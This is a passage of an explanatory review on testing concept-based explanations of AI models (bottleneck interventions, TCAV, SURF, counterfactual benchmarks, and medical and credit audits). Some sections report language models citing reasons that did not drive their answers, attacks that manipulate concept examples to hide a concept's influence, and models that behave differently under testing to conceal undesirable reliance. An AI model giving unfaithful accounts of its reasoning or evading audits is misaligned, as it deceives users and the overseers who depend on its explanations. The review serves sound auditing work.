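Correcting a concept score that is already right barely changes it. If a bird model has a concept accuracy of 95%, correcting all 112 concepts reverses only about six answers per photograph, so the test reveals little about how the model uses the other 106. Accuracy can also rise when the explanation misstates how much each concept contributes. Suppose an explanation attributes 0.8 of a grade to a spur and 0.2 to narrowing, but the predictor actually gives the spur 0.2 and narrowing 0.8. Correcting either concept would still improve the grade.

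Another problem is that the bird labels identify the species, so each correction narrows down the answer and will improve almost any predictor that uses the labels. Even models designed to leak can improve when someone corrects their concepts.

Falling accuracy is a more useful signal. Almudévar and colleagues found that correcting several concepts can increase the error of a standard bottleneck model, and attribute this to leakage. On the animal photographs, where their models retained little extra information, all the models responded to corrections almost identically. But accuracy may also fall because correcting one concept creates a combination of scores that was absent from the label predictor's training data.

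### Concepts that change together

A knee with a severely narrowed joint usually has spurs too. If an auditor sets "narrowing" to zero but leaves the scores for very large spurs unchanged, the label predictor has to grade a combination that rarely occurs in real knees. Its output may then depend on how it extrapolates, and predictors that agree on real patients could disagree here. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) also points out that, in practice, a user may have to correct several related concepts one by one.

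When someone corrects one concept, some models also update related concepts. In the sequential hard model of Havasi and colleagues, a correction directly updates only later concepts in the sequence, and updating earlier ones requires sampling. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) uses a joint normal distribution over the concept logits to represent how they vary together. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* criticizes this method for conditioning on an estimated logit instead of the correction itself, and offers an exact alternative.

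In that alternative, each image belongs to one of several hidden classes, and each class has a typical combination of concepts. Within a class, the concepts are independent. If $\pi_k$ is the probability of class $k$ before the correction, and $L_k$ is the probability that class $k$ would produce the corrected value, the new class probability is

$$\pi_k' = \frac{\pi_k L_k}{\sum_l \pi_l L_l}$$

Suppose a knee has a 40% chance of belonging to an "advanced" class, where 90% of knees have spurs and 80% have narrowing. Otherwise it belongs to an "early" class, where the figures are 20% and 10%. The model initially puts the probability of narrowing at 38%. If a radiologist confirms a spur, the chance of the advanced class rises to 75% and the chance of narrowing to 62.5%. If she rules out a spur, they fall to about 8% and 15%.

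The design had the most effective corrections on all four datasets in the paper. But when changing one concept also changes others, an intervention no longer measures the effect of that concept alone. Suppose the grade is the spur value plus 1.5 times the probability of narrowing. Changing the spur from "absent" to "present" raises the grade by 1.0 if narrowing is held fixed, but by 1.7 if the model also updates narrowing.

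The larger figure is right for a correction, because learning that a patient has a spur is evidence about the rest of the joint, but 1.0 is right for explaining how much the spur score counted. An explanation that reports one of these numbers will fail a test that measures the other, even if both calculations are right. The developer should state whether its explanation holds the other concepts fixed, and the auditor should test it the same way. The auditor can avoid testing impossible patients by using only combinations of concepts that occur in real records.

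### When the images are unfamiliar

Correcting concepts should help most when the input is unusual, such as a blurred X-ray that a radiologist can still read. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (*Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, 2025) tested this on photographs of birds, animals, faces and everyday objects. They trained models on clean images, added speckled noise to the test images, and then corrected concepts in random order. They also made incomplete versions of two datasets by keeping a random 25% of the bird concepts and 10% of the animal concepts.

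On clean images, correcting concepts helped CEM even when the concept list was incomplete. But CEM remained much less accurate on noisy images than on clean ones, even after the researchers had corrected every concept. A standard bottleneck with one number per concept was equally accurate on clean and noisy images once all its concepts were correct.

The reason is that a correction in the standard model replaces the score with a constant, so nothing from the noisy image remains in it. In CEM, the vector for a corrected concept still depends on the image. The extra information that helped on clean images becomes corrupted on noisy ones, and the correction cannot remove it. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this *leakage poisoning*, and they saw the same pattern in models with residuals. But giving up the extra information lowers accuracy on clean images. With the incomplete list, the standard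 model was right on 76% of clean animal photographs and CEM on 90%.

Their own model, MixCEM, tries to keep the benefit without the harm. For each concept it combines a fixed vector $\bar{c}_i$, the same for every image, with an image-specific part $r_i(x)$:

$$c_i = \bar{c}_i + \big(1 - H(\hat{p}_i)\big)\, r_i(x)$$

$H(\hat{p}_i)$ is the uncertainty of the concept prediction, which is 1 bit at a probability of one half and 0 when the model is certain. An uncertain prediction therefore reduces the image-specific part. After corrections on noisy animal photographs with the incomplete list, MixCEM was up to about 48% more accurate than CEM. The safeguard depends on unfamiliar images making the model uncertain, as they usually did in these experiments. It could fail if the model gives confident but wrong scores to an X-ray from a new machine.

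The researchers also propose a minimum standard suitable for an audit. After someone corrects a set of concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as a classifier that receives only those concept values. If it is less accurate, something else in the model is undoing the corrections. MixCEM met this standard on most of the datasets but fell short on those with the least reliable concept labels. A hospital could run the same comparison on X-rays from a machine the developer did not use, and a lender could run it on records from a bank that formats them differently.

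### Changing the input instead

Interventions on concept scores bypass the encoder, so they cannot show whether the dates and amounts of the nurse's payments affected the decision to refuse her. Changing the input can show this, and it also works for models without a concept layer and for purchased models whose internal values the buyer cannot see.

*CEBaB* introduced a benchmark of this kind for text in 2022. Crowdworkers rewrote 2,299 restaurant reviews to change one concept at a time, for example by making the food bad while leaving the service alone. The originals and rewrites total 15,089 texts. Five other workers checked the concepts in each text, and for 99% of the edits the majority agreed that the intended change had occurred. Workers also rated every text overall from one to five stars.

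A concept's effect on a model is the difference between the model's predictions for two versions of a review. The table shows the average effect of changing each concept from negative to positive, for people and for BERT, a language model the researchers trained to predict the ratings.

| Concept | Change in people's rating (stars) | Change in BERT's prediction (stars) |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
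| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Service affects BERT's output more than it affects people's judgments of restaurants. A faithful explanation of BERT should show the larger effect, even though it describes people's judgments less accurately. A reviewer who checks explanations against expert opinion could therefore mark a faithful one wrong.

The benchmark gives an explanation separate scores for the direction of the predicted effect, its size, and both together. It also includes a "random explainer", whose prediction is the difference between two random sets of probabilities. A simple baseline looks up another review with the desired concept values and compares the model's predictions for the two reviews. It did better than nearly all the published methods, including TCAV.

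*CEBaB* has only four concepts and short texts. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) is a harder successor with three tasks: predicting whether a nurse will face violence at work, identifying a disease from a patient's account, and rating job applications. Each task has at least eight concepts, and the researchers specified how these influence one another. In the job applications, for instance, gender affects the rating only through concepts such as education and work experience. When the researchers change a concept, the concepts that depend on it change too, and GPT-4o then writes the new text with the same author profile and outline.

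Toker and colleagues tested eight explanation methods on five models. They measured the error in each predicted effect and *order-faithfulness*, which is how often an explanation correctly identifies which of two concept changes has the larger effect on an outcome. Random ordering would score about 0.5 for order-faithfulness. The best method averaged 0.74, with an error of 0.34, where 0 is perfect. It worked like the *CEBaB* baseline but used a model trained on the task to find similar texts. Asking a language model to write the altered text scored 0.49 for order-faithfulness, although this approach had done better than matching on *CEBaB*. They suggest it did well there because people had written the reference texts and language models imitate human editing well.

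These texts are artificial and their causal rules are assumed, so the scores do not show how an explanation would perform on real patients. However, a method's ranking can reverse when the reference changes from editing one concept alone to letting that edit affect other concepts. An auditor needs to know which reference a benchmark uses before relying on its results.

### The reasons that language models give

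A language model can explain its decisions in words, often by referring to concepts. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which GPT-3.5 chose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personal traits but never gender.

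To measure such gaps, the researchers have a second language model list the concepts in a question and rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed. They then calculate two numbers for each concept. The *causal effect* is the average divergence between the answers before and after the edit:

$$\text{CE}_m = \frac{1}{|V_m|} \sum_{v \in V_m} D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(\text{answer} \mid x_{m \to v}) \,\|\, P(\text{answer} \mid x)\big)$$

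where $V_m$ is the set of alternative values for concept $m$. The other number, $\text{EE}_m$, is how often the model's explanations present the concept as a reason. Faithfulness for a question is the correlation between the two numbers across its concepts. A score of 1 means that the model cites concepts in proportion to their influence, and a score near 0 means that its citations reveal little about what moved the answer.

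Researchers tested medical explanations on 30 patient cases from licensing exams, removing one fact at a time and collecting 50 responses to each version. GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. The 90% intervals are wide (0.18 to 0.77 for GPT-3.5 and 0.01 to 0.59 for Claude), so the ranking is uncertain. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

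One case concerned a 19-year-old who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. The question asked how to manage her condition in the long term, and these were Claude's results for three of the concepts:

| Concept | Effect on the answer | Share of explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental state on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |

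A doctor who read these explanations would have checked the vital signs, which hardly influenced the answer, and overlooked the fact that influenced it most.

The measure uses divergence, which is never negative, so it cannot show whether a fact made an answer more or less likely. It also uses correlation, which ignores scale, so a model that cites every concept between 90% and 100% of the time can score 1 if its citation rates rise linearly with the concepts' effects. Matton and colleagues report that the method sometimes fails when concepts are correlated. If a case mentions both low blood pressure and a collapse, removing one may change little because the other suggests the same diagnosis. They propose changing several concepts together.

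Two clinical papers from September 2026 use simpler designs. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* deletes the relevant text and records whether the answer changes. This test is easy to interpret and does not need a second model to rewrite the case, but if the answer stays the same, it misses a fall in that answer's probability, such as from 95% to 60%. *Beyond Accuracy* adds a demographic description to the start of a case to see whether the answer stays the same. It also asks the model for a realistic change that would make another answer more appropriate. This tests whether the model can predict what would change its answer, which is different from explaining the answer it has just given.

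Some language models write down intermediate findings, which act much like a concept layer, before they decide. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) tests whether the decision depends on these findings. In one task, the model answers up to seven yes-or-no questions about a claim and then judges the claim. The researchers check whether the verdict follows from the answers, then flip answers and check whether the verdict changes as it should. A model that passes only the first check may have reached its verdict directly from the claim and produced answers that happen to fit.

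### A test protocol

An auditor can combine these methods into one procedure. Before running the model, the auditor records how the explanation predicts the decision will change for each case and concept, and whether that prediction assumes the other concepts stay fixed. Where access allows, the auditor then tests each concept twice, once by changing its score and once by changing the input. If the result matches the prediction only when the score is changed, the fault is probably in the encoder. If neither result matches, the explanation may misdescribe the label predictor, or information may be bypassing the concepts.

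The auditor should report the sign and size of the change, and how both vary between groups. Suppose the lender's explanation predicts that regular payments would lower an applicant's estimated risk of default by 6 percentage points. The auditor edits the dates and amounts in 400 applications that the model scored as "irregular income". As a control, the auditor makes an equally large edit to something that should not matter, such as the order of payments within a day.

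| Applicants | Number | Predicted change | Observed change | Sign correct | Change after control edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | 300 | −6.0 | −5.6 | 96% | −0.2 |
| Seasonal workers | 80 | −6.0 | −6.3 | 95% | +0.1 |
| Agency workers | 20 | −6.0 | −0.4 | 55% | −0.3 |
| All | 400 | −6.0 | −5.5 | 94% | −0.1 |

The overall figures look good, but the explanation fails for agency workers like the nurse. Making their payments regular has about as little effect as the control edit. This group needs more cases, because with only 20 applicants, the 95% interval for how often the effect has the predicted sign runs from about 32% to 77%.

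The auditor also needs a control with random concepts, because an explanation can get many signs right by luck. Among refused applicants, nearly every concept in the explanation pushes towards refusal, so even an explanation that names the wrong concepts will usually get the signs right. The auditor can measure this effect by randomly reassigning the predicted changes among the concepts several hundred times and scoring each version. If the shuffled explanations get 90% of the signs right, the lender's 94% is much less impressive, and the auditor should give more weight to whether the sizes of the changes match.

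## How are concept explanations of an existing black-box model tested?

A lender may keep its existing model and fit a concept explanation to it afterwards. It then has two models, one that makes decisions and one that explains them, and has to show that they agree.

The lender should measure separately how often the concept model agrees with the lender's model on refusals, because a concept model that matches 95% of all decisions could still approve 40% of the applicants the lender refused. Even perfect agreement would not show that the two models decide for the same reasons. For example, if the lender's model penalises applicants from certain neighbourhoods, and most people in those neighbourhoods have short credit histories, a concept model that uses only credit history will usually give the same answers.

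### Testing a concept direction

TCAV, the method of Kim and colleagues, tests whether moving a network's activations in a concept's direction tends to raise the score for a class, rather than trying to reproduce the model's output. In *$\alpha$-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) distinguish whether the class score is sensitive to the concept from whether the network represents the concept at all. If a linear classifier can separate the activations for striped pictures from those for random pictures, the network represents stripes, but it may not use them to recognise zebras.

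Kim and colleagues use a t-test to guard against chance results. They compute the TCAV score repeatedly, each time with new random pictures, and test whether the average differs from 0.5. At one layer of an image network, the concept "dotted" scored highly for zebras, but the test correctly rejected it.

Passing the test does not establish that a direction represents the named concept or that the concept has a large effect. Every run uses the same concept pictures, so if all the "striped" pictures show clothing, a direction that represents clothing could pass. A concept with a tiny effect could also pass. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 over 500 runs, an average of 0.52 is 4.5 standard errors from 0.5 and passes, although the concept raises the class score for barely more than half the pictures.

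The best evidence for TCAV comes from an experiment in which Kim and colleagues could check its scores against what the networks relied on. They added captions to photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks with different shares of wrong captions. They then tested the networks on photographs without captions to see how far each relied on the picture itself. All four relied mainly on the picture to recognise cabs, but what they relied on for cucumbers varied between networks. The TCAV scores closely matched both patterns. When 50 people judged from heatmaps whether the picture or the caption mattered more, they were right only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

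Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV on a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. For grade 4, TCAV gave high scores to the findings that doctors use and a low score to an irrelevant one. For grade 1, it gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm that is more typical of grade 2. The model often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, so the explanation may have revealed a real fault. However, nobody knew independently of TCAV which findings the model used.

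### Why the score can change from run to run

In *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) warn that the same analysis could give a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another. They prove that the variance of a concept direction falls roughly as $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random examples. The variance of the TCAV score, however, may not fall at all as $N$ grows, because the score counts only whether each directional derivative is positive. When a concept has almost no effect, the derivatives are close to zero and a tiny change in the direction can flip their signs. Averaging over $s$ separate runs reduces the score's variance roughly as $1/s$.

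Schnoor and colleagues instead replace each yes-or-no vote with a graded one:

$$\text{TCAV}_\alpha = \frac{1}{|X_k|}\sum_{x \in X_k} \Phi\big(\alpha\, S(x)\big)$$

Here $X_k$ is the set of pictures of class $k$, $S(x)$ is the directional derivative for picture $x$, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. With $\alpha = 5$, derivatives of 0.01 and −0.01 count as 0.52 and 0.48 instead of 1 and 0, while a derivative of 0.5 still counts as 0.99. As $\alpha$ grows, the score approaches ordinary TCAV. Assuming normally distributed scores, Schnoor and colleagues derive a value of $\alpha$ for which one direction fitted to all the examples gives the same average as the multi-run method, with no more variance. Splitting a limited supply of examples among many runs may therefore waste them.

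### Who chooses the examples?

A steadier score does not help if the examples do not represent the intended concept. Analysts take these examples from a *probe dataset*, a collection of inputs with concept labels. Ramaswamy and colleagues showed in 2023 that explanations depend heavily on the choice of probe dataset. Wenkmann and Garreau summarise the result as showing that two probe datasets can give very different directions for the same concept.

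Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that concepts were often harder for a network to learn than the classes they were meant to explain. If sclerosis is harder for a network to detect than the grade of a knee, the network is unlikely to reach the grade by first detecting sclerosis. They recommended explaining models only with concepts that are easy to learn. Nicolson and colleagues later found that concept directions also change from layer to layer, mix related concepts, and can depend on where in the image a concept appears.

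This sensitivity lets someone change the explanation without changing the model. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes how altering the pictures that define a concept changes its TCAV score. In one test, the attack made "scaly" appear much less important for every class of snake. It worked better for some classes, concepts and layers than others. *Concept activation vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates a simple attack that exploits the largely arbitrary choice of examples without the concept.

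In both cases the model's predictions stay the same, so checking its accuracy would reveal nothing. A lender could supply examples chosen to hide a concept's influence. The auditor should therefore collect a separate set of examples, repeat the analysis and report how much the result changes.

### Rebuilding the model's output

TCAV tests concepts one at a time. Methods that discover concepts automatically usually return several for each class and assign each an importance, so an auditor can test whether the concepts together reproduce the model's output. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, a 2026 conference paper by Kumar and Ahuja, proposes a measure of this called SURF (Surrogate Faithfulness).

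Many earlier evaluations deleted the most important concepts and measured how much the model's accuracy fell. Kumar and Ahuja object that covering a concept with a grey patch may not remove it cleanly, and that the altered input may be unlike anything the model has learned to handle. SURF leaves the input unchanged and uses a *surrogate*, a simple model that calculates an output from the explanation.

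The surrogate copies the form of a network's final layer, which typically computes the score for class $i$ as a weighted sum of the activations $h$. Leaving out the constant term, this is

$$y_i = h \cdot f_i = \alpha_i\,(h \cdot v_i)$$

where $v_i$ is the direction of the weights $f_i$ and $\alpha_i$ is their length. SURF replaces this single direction with the explanation's $K$ concepts for the class:

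$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_{i,k}\, P_k(h; V_i)$$

$P_k(h; V_i)$ is the score for concept $k$ and $\alpha_{i,k}$ is its stated importance. The surrogate has nothing to train, so it cannot learn to compensate for bad concepts. SURF compares the class scores directly, and also compares the probabilities for each input through

$$\text{EMD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - \hat{p}_i|$$

If the model assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to three grades, and the surrogate assigns 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the EMD is 0.2. An EMD of 0 means the two sets of probabilities are identical, and 1 means they do not overlap.

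Kumar and Ahuja tested SURF itself on three explanations they made of a network that classifies photographs of objects. The first used the network's own final-layer weights, so it was perfectly faithful. The second kept the directions of those weights but used random importances, and the third used random directions and importances. A sound measure should give a higher error for each successive explanation. The table compares the EMD from SURF with results from the surrogates of two earlier methods, ICE and ConceptSHAP.

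| Surrogate | Network's own weights | Random importances | Random directions and importances |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |
| SURF | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |

The ICE surrogate does not use the concepts' importance scores, so it cannot detect errors in them. The ConceptSHAP surrogate, which underlies Yeh and colleagues' completeness score, trains a network with about a million parameters to rebuild the activations. With this surrogate, random concepts scored as more faithful than the explained model's own weights. A completeness score for discovered concepts therefore needs to be compared with the score for random ones, because a high score may come from the surrogate's training rather than from the concepts.

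SURF was bound to give the network's own weights a perfect score, because its surrogate has the same form as the network's final layer. The result for random importances is more informative, but it is so close to the result for complete randomness that the EMD may not distinguish a partly correct explanation from a worthless one. The surrogate with random importances also picked the network's top class for 97.5% of images, so agreement on the top class is very weak evidence for an explanation.

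Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven methods on the same task, allowing each five concepts per class:

| Method | How it represents or finds concepts | EMD | Same top class as the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Sparse list of features | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | Groups of directions, with image segmentation | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | Groups of directions | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | Matrix factorisation | 0.628 | 98.9% |
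| CRAFT | Repeated matrix factorisation | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | Directions chosen for completeness | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | Singular value decomposition | 0.932 | 0.2% |

They conclude that none of the methods is faithful. Even the sparse autoencoder put about a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes. The ranking also depends on the task. MCD did better than the sparse autoencoder at predicting facial attributes. The sparse autoencoder had an average error of 3.7 years when estimating ages, compared with 32.6 years for CDISCO.

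One likely cause is that most of these methods find a class's concepts using only images of that class, so the concepts work badly on other images. As concepts were added, MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily before levelling off, but four of the seven methods barely improved or got worse on at least one measure.

SURF covers only the final layer and does not test whether people can understand the concepts. The network's own weights get a perfect score, even though they are the numbers the explanation was supposed to make understandable.

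An explanation may also stop matching the model when inputs are unusual. In an earlier preprint of the same work, Kumar and Ahuja (2025) made small changes to 100 images to disrupt the network's output, without refitting the explanations. Unlike the attacks on concept examples, this attack changes the model's prediction. The explanations' error in class scores rose for all five methods, but their error in probabilities rose significantly for only two.

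### When a new classifier hides bad concepts

A post hoc bottleneck goes further than a surrogate because it trains a new classifier on the concept scores. That classifier can undo whatever the concept directions did to the activations. Suppose a network has two activations, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and two arbitrary directions give the scores $s_1 = a_1 + 2a_2$ and $s_2 = 3a_1 - a_2$. Then

$$a_1 = \frac{s_1 + 2s_2}{7}, \qquad a_2 = \frac{3s_1 - s_2}{7}$$

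A classifier that receives $s_1$ and $s_2$ can therefore do anything the original could do with $a_1$ and $a_2$, even if someone has named the scores "bone spur" and "sclerosis". Real networks have hundreds of activations, but these often vary in far fewer independent ways, so a modest number of random scores may be enough. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Schmalwasser and colleagues found that random directions gave about the same accuracy as the same number of concepts from published post hoc methods.

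One test for hidden errors used artificial images of single objects with a known shape, colour and texture. For each set of concepts, it compared the bottleneck's own trained classifier with a fixed rule that gives the right class whenever the concept values are right. Unlike the trained classifier, the fixed rule cannot adapt to concept values that represent something other than the named concept.

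| Source of the concepts | Concept accuracy on task images | Accuracy, trained classifier | Accuracy, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task images, correct labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Abstract patterns, correct labels | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Task images, 25% random label errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Task images, labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Task images, labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

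The concepts learned from abstract patterns were 98% accurate on other images of that kind. A developer who tested them only on such images would have expected them to work, and the trained classifier would have hidden the failure. Similarly, a developer might train the concept "irregular border" on textbook photographs and then apply it to pictures from a clinic's phone cameras.

Schmalwasser and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no concept labels for the task. The analyst trains a classifier to tell the two sets of images apart from their activations. If its error rate is $\epsilon$, the estimated distance between the sets is

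$$\hat{d} = 2(1 - 2\epsilon)$$

The distance is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 1.8 if it is wrong 5% of the time. On the artificial images, the correlation between this distance and the loss of concept accuracy was above 0.9. A large distance does not prove that a concept has failed, since the classifier could separate the datasets by a difference in the background that doesn't affect the concept. The auditor would still need some concept labels for the task images to check whether the concept has failed.

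The table also shows that random label errors did little damage, because they largely cancelled out in training. Systematic errors, such as labelling every picture of water "boat", do not cancel out. To detect them, Schmalwasser and colleagues measure how strongly the label errors correlate with the network's activations. The average correlation was 0.142 for Grounding DINO and 0.152 for CLIP, so they would prefer Grounding DINO by this criterion. Yet the bottleneck trained on Grounding DINO's labels did far worse under the fixed rule. The two bottlenecks also used different training methods, but such a small difference in correlation is still a poor basis for choosing a labeller.

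### Is the concept in the picture?

Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, tested the post hoc bottleneck of Yuksekgonul and colleagues on the CUB bird photographs. They multiplied each concept's score by its weight for the predicted species and checked whether the concept with the largest product was present in the photograph. According to the dataset's labels, it was present in 49% of all photographs and in 55% of those the model classified correctly. For one American redstart, the top concept was "white throat", though the bird's throat is black.

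These figures may overstate the failure. In a weighted sum, a negative score multiplied by a negative weight counts in favour of a species, so the *lack* of a white throat could be a sound reason for choosing "American redstart". The explanation would then mislead only by omitting the word "no". An auditor should record the signs of the score and the weight before counting an absent concept as an error.

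Aysel and colleagues also mapped where in the photograph each concept score came from. They matched 89 of the 112 concepts to body parts and checked whether the centre of the right part fell within the most active area of the map. When that area covered a twelfth of the photograph, it contained the centre for only 13% of top concepts, compared with about 8% expected for an area placed at random. When it covered half the photograph, it contained the centre for 59%. Bottleneck models trained with concepts also did badly on such tests, so poor location scores are not unique to post hoc methods.

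### ConceptSMILE

An auditor who cannot see inside a system can still change its input and observe the concept scores it returns. In *ConceptSMILE* (July 2026), Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues turn this into a procedure and test it on photographs of the retina.

They divide each photograph into about seven regions and make 50 versions with different regions blacked out. For each version, they record how much the scores for "lesion", "blood vessels" and "optic disc" change. They then train XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, to predict these changes from the list of hidden regions. Versions closer to the original photograph count for more, with a weight of

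$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two images in the activations of a separate vision network and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls. The trained model indicates which regions matter most for each concept.

The procedure checks whether those regions match the medical evidence, how well XGBoost predicts the changes, whether hiding more of the relevant evidence changes the score more, whether the explanation remains stable when a date or logo is added, and whether repeated runs agree. Mollapour and colleagues applied it to MedSAM, which outlines structures in medical images, and to Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model that answered questions about the same concepts. They used 40 photographs, ten from each of four public datasets.

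No system was best on every measure. In all four datasets, the more of the blood vessels the researchers hid, the more the language model's vessel score changed, with correlations of about 0.6 to 0.7. Adding a date hardly changed MedSAM's explanations for the optic disc, but adding a hospital logo substantially changed its explanations for blood vessels.

The results for lesions show why the measures should be interpreted separately. XGBoost predicted the changes in MedSAM's lesion score well, with an $R^2$ of 0.84 to 0.89, where 1 is perfect. But the regions it identified matched the actual lesions worse than guessing would, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.18 to 0.37. A high $R^2$ shows only that the score changes predictably when regions are hidden, so a score that responded predictably to a logo would also have a high $R^2$.

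For the language model, six of the location figures for one dataset are identical to six $R^2$ figures for another. This suggests a copying error, so these results need checking.

The study is also small, and a region covering about a seventh of the retina is far too coarse to isolate a tiny aneurysm. The black patches are unrealistic, and no eye doctors assessed the explanations. A more basic limit for an auditor is that neither system made a diagnosis in the experiment. It tested how concept scores depend on the image, so it cannot show whether a diagnosis depends on those scores.

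### What each level of access allows

A hospital or lender that buys a model may be able to submit cases and see only the answers. The tests available to it are quite different from those open to someone who has the network itself:

| What the auditor can see | Possible tests | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Final outputs | Edit the input and compare the change with the explanation's prediction; measure agreement with a separate concept model | How the model reached its output |
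| Final outputs and concept scores | ConceptSMILE; accuracy of concepts on task data | Whether the decision uses those scores |
| Activations and gradients at a chosen layer | TCAV with the auditor's own examples; comparison of probe and task data | Whether the tested concepts account for the whole output |
| Activations and weights of the final layer | SURF; comparison with random concepts | What happens in earlier layers, and whether the names are right |

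An auditor who sees only a model's outputs can prove an explanation wrong by editing the input, as in the earlier test on agency workers. Confirming an explanation is harder, but if it correctly predicts the effect of an edit in all of 300 randomly chosen cases, the auditor can be 95% confident that its failure rate for similar cases and edits is below about 1%.

That limit does not cover a model that behaves differently during testing. Kumar and Ahuja cite earlier research in which a model's different responses to unrealistic inputs hid its reliance on undesirable features. Such reliance is harder to hide when testers use edits that could pass for real records or compare real applicants who differ mainly in one concept.

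A provider can also cut off query access. Mollapour and colleagues had to leave Gemini out of their main experiment because sending it thousands of altered retinal images appeared to trigger Google's safety or usage restrictions. A buyer that plans to test a model this way should get permission for bulk queries before signing the contract.

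## What have studies in medicine and credit found?

Most of the tests described so far used photographs of birds or everyday objects. There are also studies in medicine, mainly on skin cancer, including experiments with practising doctors. But most explanations in medicine don't use concepts. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools*, a systematic review, found 26 papers on explainable AI for skin cancer. Seventeen gave explanations as images, such as heatmaps, and only eight used text based on concepts that dermatologists know. There is far less evidence on concepts in credit.

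### Concept models at other hospitals

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) trained a network to tell melanomas from moles and to name the features dermatologists look for. On images from the same sources as its training data, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on melanomas and moles) was 86.5%, compared with 83.6% for an ordinary network. On images from a clinic that had supplied no training data, its balanced accuracy was 76.9%, compared with 77.1% for the ordinary network. Learning concepts therefore did not reduce accuracy, but it also did not prevent the drop at a new clinic.

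Diagnostic accuracy doesn't show whether a model's concepts still work elsewhere. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, trained a network on dermatologists' labels for the seven-point checklist, a standard list of warning signs for melanoma. Its average area under the ROC curve was 0.85 on the original collection. On 200 images from another centre, it scored 0.84 to 0.92 for three of the signs but only 0.58 for an atypical pigment network, which is barely better than guessing. However, the original test counted any pigment network, while the outside test counted only atypical ones, which are harder to identify and are the ones that matter for melanoma. The images were also only 128 pixels wide, which may have hidden fine lines.

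The checklist is also incomplete. Rahman and colleagues cite a finding that 30.3% of the images in the original collection have the same seven labels as an image with a different diagnosis. A strict bottleneck using these labels could not diagnose all of those images correctly, even if it predicted every label correctly.

Researchers have also applied concept models to chest X-rays, in *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026), and to acute respiratory distress syndrome, a form of lung failure, in *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025). For patient records, *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Brown, Havasi and Doshi-Velez, 2024) describes a method that proposes several sets of concepts that predict the outcome and lets an expert choose the one that best fits their expectations.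 Without using any concept labels, the method found four of five concepts the researchers had defined in advance. The expert's choice makes the model easier to understand, but an expert who always chooses the familiar set may never learn that an unexpected one predicts just as well.

### Dermatologists name what changed

Testing a classifier against a list of concepts drawn up in advance can't reveal that it uses something outside the list. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues instead first found changes to an image that altered a classifier's output, and then asked dermatologists to name those changes. They described this work in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023). The journal version is *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).

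One study audited five skin cancer classifiers, two of them from consumer smartphone apps. For each classifier, the researchers trained generative models to redraw a photograph in two versions, one that the classifier scored as benign and one as malignant. Both versions had to look realistic and resemble the original, and the training discouraged changes that did not affect the classifier. The pairs contained thousands of images in total. Two dermatologists independently examined them in random order, without knowing which version was which, and recorded the differences.

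Darker pigmentation of the lesion was the most common difference between the paired images for every classifier. It usually shifted the output towards malignant, which matches how dermatologists interpret it. The exception was ModelDerm, an academic classifier trained only on ordinary photographs, when it was given images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument. The dermatologists also noted differences in the skin around the lesion, including hair, brown spots, skin grooves and a pink tint. For one classifier, 42% of the pairs differed in how pink the background was. None of these background features is an established sign of melanoma.

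DeGrave and colleagues tested the effect of the pink tint directly by shifting the colour of 20,260 real images. The classifiers responded as the generated pairs had suggested. The classifier DeepDerm rated pinker images as more benign, with its output falling by up to 0.17, while Scanoma, one of the apps, rated them as more malignant. A different lamp or camera setting could therefore change a patient's result.

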